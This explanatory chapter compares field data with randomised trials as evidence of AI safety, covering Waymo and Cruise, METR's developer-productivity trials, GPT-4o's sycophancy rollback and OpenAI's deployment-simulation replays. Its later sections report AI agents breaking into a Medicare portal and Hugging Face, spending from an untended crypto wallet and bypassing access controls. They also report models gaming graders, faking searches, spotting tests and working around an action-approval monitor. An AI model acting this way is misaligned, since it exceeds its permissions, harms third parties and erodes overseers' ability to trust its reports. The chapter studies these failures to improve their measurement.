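The first repair shows the risk of relying on field data after an update. Waymo had driven on freeways for months, identified the fault and changed the software, but its cars entered closed lanes again. The Department of Motor Vehicles now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. Collecting that evidence in the field would require letting them back on first, so Waymo will presumably need designed tests.

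### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

Field data also depend on the company's willingness to hand them over. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

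California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the point where the car stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown officials the full video.

The record omitted the dragging, which was the most important fact for judging the software. Another driver had caused the original collision, and a human at the wheel of the second car might have hit the woman too. But a person who knew that someone was under the car would not have driven on. A table of crash rates would have listed the event as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged her.

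Outsiders could not calculate Cruise's crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but had no mileage to divide them by. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so.

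## Randomised trials of what AI does for its users

It is much harder to tell whether an AI assistant has saved a programmer time than whether a car has crashed, because nobody sees how long the same job would have taken without the assistant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial on this question in early 2025. AI made the developers who took part slower, though they were confident it had made them faster.

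### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on large, mature projects with which they had an average of five years' experience.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and 136 of them allowed AI. On those tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

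The developers defined their tasks before randomisation, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier workplace studies measured output by lines of code or the number of code changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

The trial's main measure was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The researchers adjusted this for the difficulty of the tasks, because those that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

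| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time ran from 2% to 39%.

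The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long job from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after using it throughout the trial.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

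### How a survey or a usage log would have misled

A survey of these developers would have indicated a time saving of about 20%, when they actually took longer. A larger survey would not have corrected this if everyone made the same mistake.

A company that saw only a usage log would have found it just as encouraging. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. They also wrote 47% more code for each hour of work they had forecast, although that difference could be due to chance.

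Comparing logged tasks done with and without AI could also be misleading. Suppose a developer has ten easy tasks that take one hour each and ten hard ones that take three. She uses AI for eight of the easy tasks and two of the hard ones. If AI has no effect, her tasks with AI will average 1.4 hours and the others 2.6, so AI will seem to save 46% of her time. Even if AI makes every task take 19% longer, it will still seem to save 36%. The easy tasks bias this comparison in the same way that healthy people did in the useless pill example.

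Even a real increase in code can overstate the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer jobs by themselves, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

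These problems matter for safety decisions as well as for productivity. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a February 2026 risk report, which covered how far AI might speed up AI research. METR's review (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Objections to the trial

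The sixteen developers were a small and unusual group. They knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant, and they seemed to lose more time on the tasks they knew best. The paper warns against applying the result to beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before and those who had not, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings weaken another objection, that the developers had not learned to use the tools properly, though hundreds of hours of practice might still make a difference.

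Trials of AI coding assistants can't be blinded, because developers know whether the assistant is switched on. Several participants in METR's trial said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was sensible. One also wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial made AI look less helpful than it was.

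These objections mostly limit how widely the result applies. They give much less reason to trust the developers' own estimates, because the developers were judging the same tasks that the trial measured.

### The follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

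| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the new estimates suggest that the later tools saved time, though both are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more and more developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

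Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves no time on 70 of them and 80% of the time on the other 30, so it saves 24% overall. If the developer leaves 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10% on the remaining 80. Random assignment is still valid for those 80 tasks, but they are no longer typical of the developer's work.

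Dropping tasks after they have been randomly assigned is worse, because it biases the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, only easier tasks remain in the group without AI, and working with AI looks slower than it is.

Timing the work had also become harder, because a developer may do something else while an AI agent works on a job, and it is then unclear how many hours the job took. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, but that the data are very weak evidence of its size.

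### What is known about current tools

The 2025 slowdown was found with the tools of early 2025, so it is not evidence that AI slows developers down now. By February 2026, METR itself thought AI was probably saving developers more time than before. Most of the newer evidence points to large gains, but little of it comes from randomised trials.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

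The survey has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR measured a slowdown among other developers at about that time. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

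Estimates from usage records vary even more widely. METR (2026) used January 2026 transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks done with Anthropic's coding agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR describes this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If a researcher spends a share *β* of the time on coding, code output rises by a factor *M*, and everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives a rise in total output of

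*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. This estimate depends heavily on quantities nobody has measured well. If coding took only 30% of the time, *U* would be about 1.9. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough estimate from the 2025 trial, *M* is about 4.4 and *U* is about 2.1, even with *β* at 0.5. Kwa's best guess for *U* is about 2.5, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

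METR has also used internal data and interviews to examine the overall pace of AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but that share is largely a judgement because there was no comparable company without AI.

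The most recent randomised evidence is a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The pilot randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

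Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so the design avoids the reluctance that spoiled the follow-up. However, it measures only the advantage of one model over another. Similarly, a trial of a new drug against an older one shows how the new drug compares with no treatment only if the older drug's effect is already known. The pilot also covers a single task with a result that a computer can measure, and the advantage may be smaller in work that is harder to score.

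### A randomised trial of a risk

Randomised trials can also test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in laboratory biology to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The share who completed the work did not differ significantly between the two groups (5.2% with the models and 6.6% without).

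This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and later models may help more.

Waiting for field data would be the wrong way to study this risk, because withdrawing a model would not undo a biological attack. Even a million users without a known attack would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, that record would be compatible with a rate of up to three attackers per million users, which could be far too many if each could kill thousands of people.

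Usage records would be poor evidence even after an attack. People planning one have strong reasons to hide it, and a log of their questions would not show whether they could have managed with a search engine. A randomised trial can test this before release by measuring performance on safer stand-in tasks. But success on those tasks may not predict success in a real attack, much as a drug's effect on a laboratory measure may not predict whether patients live longer.

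### Cost, delay and the missing control group

METR's first trial must have cost about $74,000 in developers' time alone, at $150 an hour. Halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many tasks, raising that cost to about $300,000. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI will take longer relative to those done with it.

A trial can also be out of date by the time it is published. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If a trial of a general-purpose model needed years of follow-up, as the MASAI mammography trial did, most users would have replaced the model before the results appeared. But MASAI took years because its outcome took years to observe, not because it was randomised, and METR's pilot needed only eight hours of work from each participant.

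Finding a control group that has not already used AI is a harder problem. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A control group drawn from these users would be people who had just lost a tool they relied on. Some of the tool's measured benefit would then reflect the harm of taking it away, as in the IMPACT inhaler trial.

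METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It has also suggested asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them by lottery. The lottery would make the answers more honest and create a control group.

### Randomising who gets access, and when

A company that releases a tool in stages can choose the order at random, which is called *staggered access*. Suppose 60 teams are waiting for a new assistant, and a lottery picks ten of them each month to receive it. In the third month, 30 teams have the assistant and 30 are still waiting, and the difference between the two groups' results that month is a fair estimate of its effect. Every team gets the assistant within six months, and the company loses nothing by drawing lots if it could not have supplied all 60 at once.

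The firms in Chen and Stratton's study also adopted AI at different times, but each chose its own date instead of having it set by lottery. Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not. If output rose by 30% at the adopters and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the firms. It does not correct the estimate if firms tend to buy AI tools just as they start to expand for other reasons. A lottery would make such expansion equally likely in both groups.

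Staggered access works only while some people are still waiting, so it can't measure effects that take years to appear. It also fails if employees on the waiting list use a similar tool from another company.

When a tool is already open to everyone, researchers can use an *encouragement design*. They randomly choose some people to receive an invitation, free training or a discount, and then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. Let *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> be the average outcomes with and without the offer, and *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>0</sub> the shares of people who use the tool. The effect of using it is

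(*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) / (*U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose 60% of invited developers use an assistant and 20% of the others do. The invited group finishes an average of 10.8 tasks a month and the other group 10.0. The invitation raised output by 0.8 tasks per person but changed the behaviour of only 40% of people, so the assistant added an average of 0.8/0.4, or two, tasks a month for those people. The calculation assumes that the invitation affects output only by getting people to use the assistant, and that it discourages nobody from using it. If the invitation includes training that would make anyone a better programmer, the estimate will be too high.

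The result describes people an invitation can persuade to use the assistant. It may not apply to enthusiasts, who would have used it anyway, or to people who ignored the offer. The method also becomes much less precise as more people use the tool. If 90% of people already use it and an invitation raises that to 95%, the invitation changes the behaviour of one eighth as many people as one that raises use by 40 percentage points, and the study needs about 64 times as many participants for the same precision. Developers who want this evidence therefore have to plan for it at release, while many people have yet to try the tool.

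## Frontier models: what designed tests and records of use each reveal

In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update within days because it made the chatbot flatter people. The company's earlier tests included a randomised comparison on real users, but this did not reveal the fault, which became apparent in ordinary use. By contrast, METR's randomised trial of early 2025 revealed a slowdown that the developers taking part had not noticed.

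### The update that flattered its users

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. Developers shape such a model partly with *reward signals*, which are scores that software gives the model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

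The result was *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user even when that means being less honest or giving worse advice. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

Before release, the company ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. It then ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

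Expert testers also talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy and were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to good quantitative results than to a few people's unease, and released the model.

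The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

### Why randomisation did not help

The A/B test was probably right about whether users liked the new version. But OpenAI needed to know whether the new version was good for users, and ratings could not show that. Similarly, if a pill lifted patients' mood but damaged their hearts, a randomised trial that recorded only mood would make the pill look beneficial, and a larger trial would only make that result more precise.

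Ratings were an especially poor choice here because OpenAI had also used them in training. If a model learns to collect thumbs-ups by flattering people, flattery will also raise its score on a test that counts thumbs-ups.

Recording harm directly might not have solved the problem. Suppose the update raises the share of approving ratings from 70% to 73%, and the share of conversations in which the model encourages a dangerous decision from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. With 10,000 conversations in each group, the test will show about 300 more approving ratings, far more than chance would normally produce. It will also show about three dangerous conversations with the update and one without it, a difference that could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and at that scale a rise of 2 in 10,000 would matter a great deal.

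It is better to test for the behaviour that leads to the harm, because the behaviour is much more common than the harm. An evaluator can write conversations in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model agrees. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

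Field data worked well here, revealing the fault in about two days, while outside researchers took three years to publish their test of Epic's sepsis model. But the fault was common, users could see it in a single conversation, and OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone. Finding it this way also exposed an enormous number of people to it. The A/B test had already put the update in front of real users, so reading a few hundred of their conversations more closely might have been enough to find the fault.

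### The agent incidents of 2026

Faults in AI agents can be harder to see, because an agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody watches. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of other cases.

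*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. All are examples of *misalignment*, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In one, an agent got round the access controls on a government website to download hospital statistics. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

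The best documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that.

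OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The Australian prime minister still complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Several of the other cases also happened during testing, so they are not records of customer use. The models customers use have more safeguards but also far more opportunities to go wrong, and the reports cannot show which matters more. The incidents are evidence that testing before release can itself cause harm. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

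### What a count of incidents can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. The Medicare breach, for example, proved that an agent with an innocent research task can break into a government server.

A detailed report can also help to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. In the hospital statistics case, the AI model that graded the agent's work marked some responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently treating the unauthorised access as a problem. Forlini also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that graders had rewarded successful cheating before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the agents had much the same problem as the flattering chatbot, because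 training rewarded a score that left out something important.

A list of incidents cannot give the rate at which they happen. Suppose a developer's agents complete *N* sessions, each with a chance *p* of an incident. If the developer detects a share *d* of the incidents and publishes a share *r* of those it detects, the expected number of published incidents is

*k* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

To work out *p* from *k*, an outsider has to know the other three numbers. The table shows two imaginary developers.

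| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Published incidents | 20 | 5 |
| Sessions | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
| Share of those published | 100% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 25 | 40 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 2.5 | 40 |

Developer B has published a quarter as many incidents as Developer A, but its agents are 16 times as likely to cause one. A regulator that judged developers by the published count would punish A for its better monitoring and greater openness.

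Outsiders know *k* for OpenAI but have only a vague idea of *N*. Dividing 19 by two billion runs would give about one incident per 100 million, but the true rate could be many times higher. Detection was certainly incomplete at first. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described in detail.

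Publication was also selective. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and the company told the public only after Reuters had reported the story. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones it had already shared. That policy is reasonable if the aim is to show what kinds of failure exist, but it makes a failure rate impossible to calculate because it leaves out repeated cases.

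The number of incidents in the wiki case also depends on the unit used. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, which could count as one incident or as thousands. The same difficulty arose with crashes and crashed vehicles in Waymo's figures.

Late discovery also distorts the trend. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but OpenAI took two or three months to find some of the June incidents, so by October it might not have found all of those from August and September. The agents may also have behaved better after June, and OpenAI's new restrictions may well have helped. Anyone who judged the agents from published reports at the start of July would have seen none of the four cases added in October.

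METR keeps a broader catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and took steps to conceal its actions. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This is much weaker evidence about agents in general than about these 44, because a case where the agent erased the evidence would probably never have entered the catalogue.

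### Why designed tests are not enough

Incident counts are poor measures of risk, but field data can reveal failures that no evaluator thought to test for. OpenAI reports that during limited use within the company, a model working on long tasks learned the blind spots of the system that approved its actions and worked around them. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed, which its evaluators might not otherwise have known to test for.

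Models can also recognise some tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work.

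| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Mathematics contest questions | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's intentions, and reward hacking means cheating to get a good score. The first column of figures is less alarming than it looks, because the copy was answering a direct question and seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style wording. A model that recognises a mathematics contest can also still solve the problems honestly. OpenAI adds that many of its traditional tests use real conversations, which should look less artificial.

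The other two columns matter more for safety tests. A model that reasons about how it will be graded may behave better than usual, as people do when they know they are in a study. OpenAI says awareness of being tested has already affected the results of misalignment tests.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests will see about one violation, while the same number of ordinary sessions would have produced about 100.

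### Searching records of use without exposing users

A developer can look for problems in real conversations, but people tell chatbots things they would not want its staff to read. Privacy-preserving analysis tries to avoid having staff read them. Software first removes names and other identifying details. An AI model then reads the conversations and labels or groups them, and the researchers report only totals and common themes. This protects privacy better than having staff read the originals, although removing names does not always hide who someone is.

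OpenAI has used AI judges to search past conversations, from people whose settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood gets worse. The judges then examine whether the model did something wrong. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

That is useful for deciding where to look first, but most breaches may still be elsewhere. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a breach compared with 1% of the rest, only about 18% of all breaches are in the group the judges examine. The method also seems badly suited to the GPT-4o problem, because flattery tends to improve people's mood, and to cases where someone gets help with a crime, because that person will probably be pleased.

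Before people use a model, a developer cannot predict its behaviour from this search or from an incident report. To make such predictions, Williams and colleagues combined records of past use with a new model.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Their method, *deployment simulation*, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details.
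2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Use AI graders to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts in real conversations and compare.

Replaying past conversations resembles the silent tests of the sepsis model and the mammography software. The method works less well for a chatbot, because people's messages depend on what the previous model told them. But it largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

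The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They had changed the method slightly after the model's release, so these predictions were not quite forecasts.

They compared replay with two simpler ways of predicting how often the new model would misbehave. One used OpenAI's existing tests with *challenging prompts*, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material. The other assumed that the rate would be the same as the old model's.

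Across the releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. The next table shows how often replay came closer to the actual rate for GPT-5.4.

| Rival method | Kinds of misbehaviour compared | Replay was closer |
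|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 9 | 6 |
| Assume no change | 20 | 11 |
| Assume no change, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 |
| Assume no change, where the rate changed by less | 9 | 3 |

Overall, replay did not do better than assuming no change. It did better where the rate had changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful. But a developer does not know before a release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot trust replay only in those cases.

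The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast that only got their order right would also produce a high correlation.

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since dealt with what it believes was the main cause.

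Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find unfamiliar problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have detected it before release. This is only one example, and they already knew what had gone wrong. Replay could plausibly have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy too, since flattery is visible in a single answer, but only if the graders treated flattery as a fault.

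Agents are harder to replay because they act on outside systems. If the new model sends a request to a live website, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict, as happened with Medicare. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the replies from the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, past replies from similar tools and read-only access to some services. An AI judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulating model had these materials, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

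Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An outside evaluator could therefore estimate roughly how often a model misbehaves without the developer's records, at least in ordinary chat.

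Replay also makes an earlier model's records more useful before a new model's first release. The developer can observe the new model's answers directly, but still has to assume that users' requests will stay similar. This assumption will be weakest when the new model can do things its predecessor could not, because people will then ask for different things.

### A million clean sessions

None of these methods handles rare events well. By the rule of three, a million sessions without an event are still consistent with a rate of about 3,000 events in a billion sessions. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations above their threshold of about 3 in 100,000, but a problem just below that threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

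The bound also assumes that monitoring catches every event. If it catches only one in ten, the bound from a million sessions with no detected events rises to about 30,000 events per billion sessions.

One remedy is to concentrate on risky conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and a certain failure can happen only in those conversations. A million conversations on that subject without the failure are then as informative about it as a billion ordinary ones without it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling this way and correcting for the unrepresentative sample. But it is hard to know which conversations to choose. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, a subject few people would have classed as dangerous.

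Frequent replacement of models undermines the rule's assumption of a constant risk. A developer might have a billion clean sessions, of which the current model accounts for 50 million. The upper bound is 3 events per billion sessions if all its models carry the same risk, but 60 per billion if only the current model's record counts. The wallet incident happened in June with a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and OpenAI discovered it in September, the month it was introducing the successor, GPT-6 Astra.

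A new model can also change how many incidents the developer detects. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. If monitors catch fewer incidents as a result, the published count will fall even if the model behaves no better.

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

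People who want to misuse a model pose a different problem because they learn from failure and from each other. Suppose ten people in a million sessions try to get dangerous help, and all fail. The next week, one of them finds a method that works and posts it online, and 1,000 others copy it. The earlier record was accurate, but it covered only methods that people have since abandoned. Misusers can also keep their conversations out of the data. The replay study used only conversations that people had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models, and it excluded temporary chats.

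The hardest risk to assess from records of use is an event so harmful that even one would be too many. Suppose a certain misuse would kill 10,000 people, and society will accept at most one death a year from it on average. The event can happen no more than once in 10,000 years on average. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without the event, at the same level of use, to establish that. Adding users would not shorten this time, because each additional session is another chance for the event to happen. Developers have to assess such a risk by other means, including randomised trials like the one with biology novices.

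## What reviewers of frontier models are shown before release

Most of the public evidence about a frontier model's dangers at release comes from its developer. In a *system card*, the developer describes how it and its partners tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic also publishes *risk reports*, in which it assesses particular dangers, such as AI speeding up AI research.

These reports are the closest equivalent in AI to the qualified data summaries that the FDA may review under section 3031 of the Cures Act. In both cases, the company that wants to sell the product writes the summary, but the two otherwise have little in common.

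| | Qualified data summary | Safety report on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An approved drug with acceptable safety data | Often a model that few people outside the company have used |
| Underlying records | The company must submit them to the FDA | The developer keeps them and chooses what to share |
| Decision | The FDA can refuse the new use | The developer normally decides whether to release the model |

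### Tests, records and judgement

Claims in safety reports can rest on designed tests, field data or judgement. Designed tests are the easiest to check, because an outside team can run its own. For OpenAI's July 2026 system card, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release.

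OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists worked through biological scenarios with versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that refused nothing, and scored how useful the guidance was. OpenAI wanted to know how far the models could move a novice towards competent work. The scores can look like test results, but the experts were estimating how much a novice would benefit, not measuring it. Experts' estimates can be wrong. In METR's trial of early 2025, economists and machine learning experts forecast that AI would save programmers almost 40% of their time, but it slowed them down. A trial like the one with biology novices is a much better check.

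The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of field data in a safety report. METR concluded that the section containing the survey did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR could examine the argument closely because it had more than the published text. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

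The published version of Anthropic's August 2026 report described the speed-up of the company's research from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was worded with less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

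The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's own later estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the evidence could not really distinguish a factor just below 2 from one just above it. A reader of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

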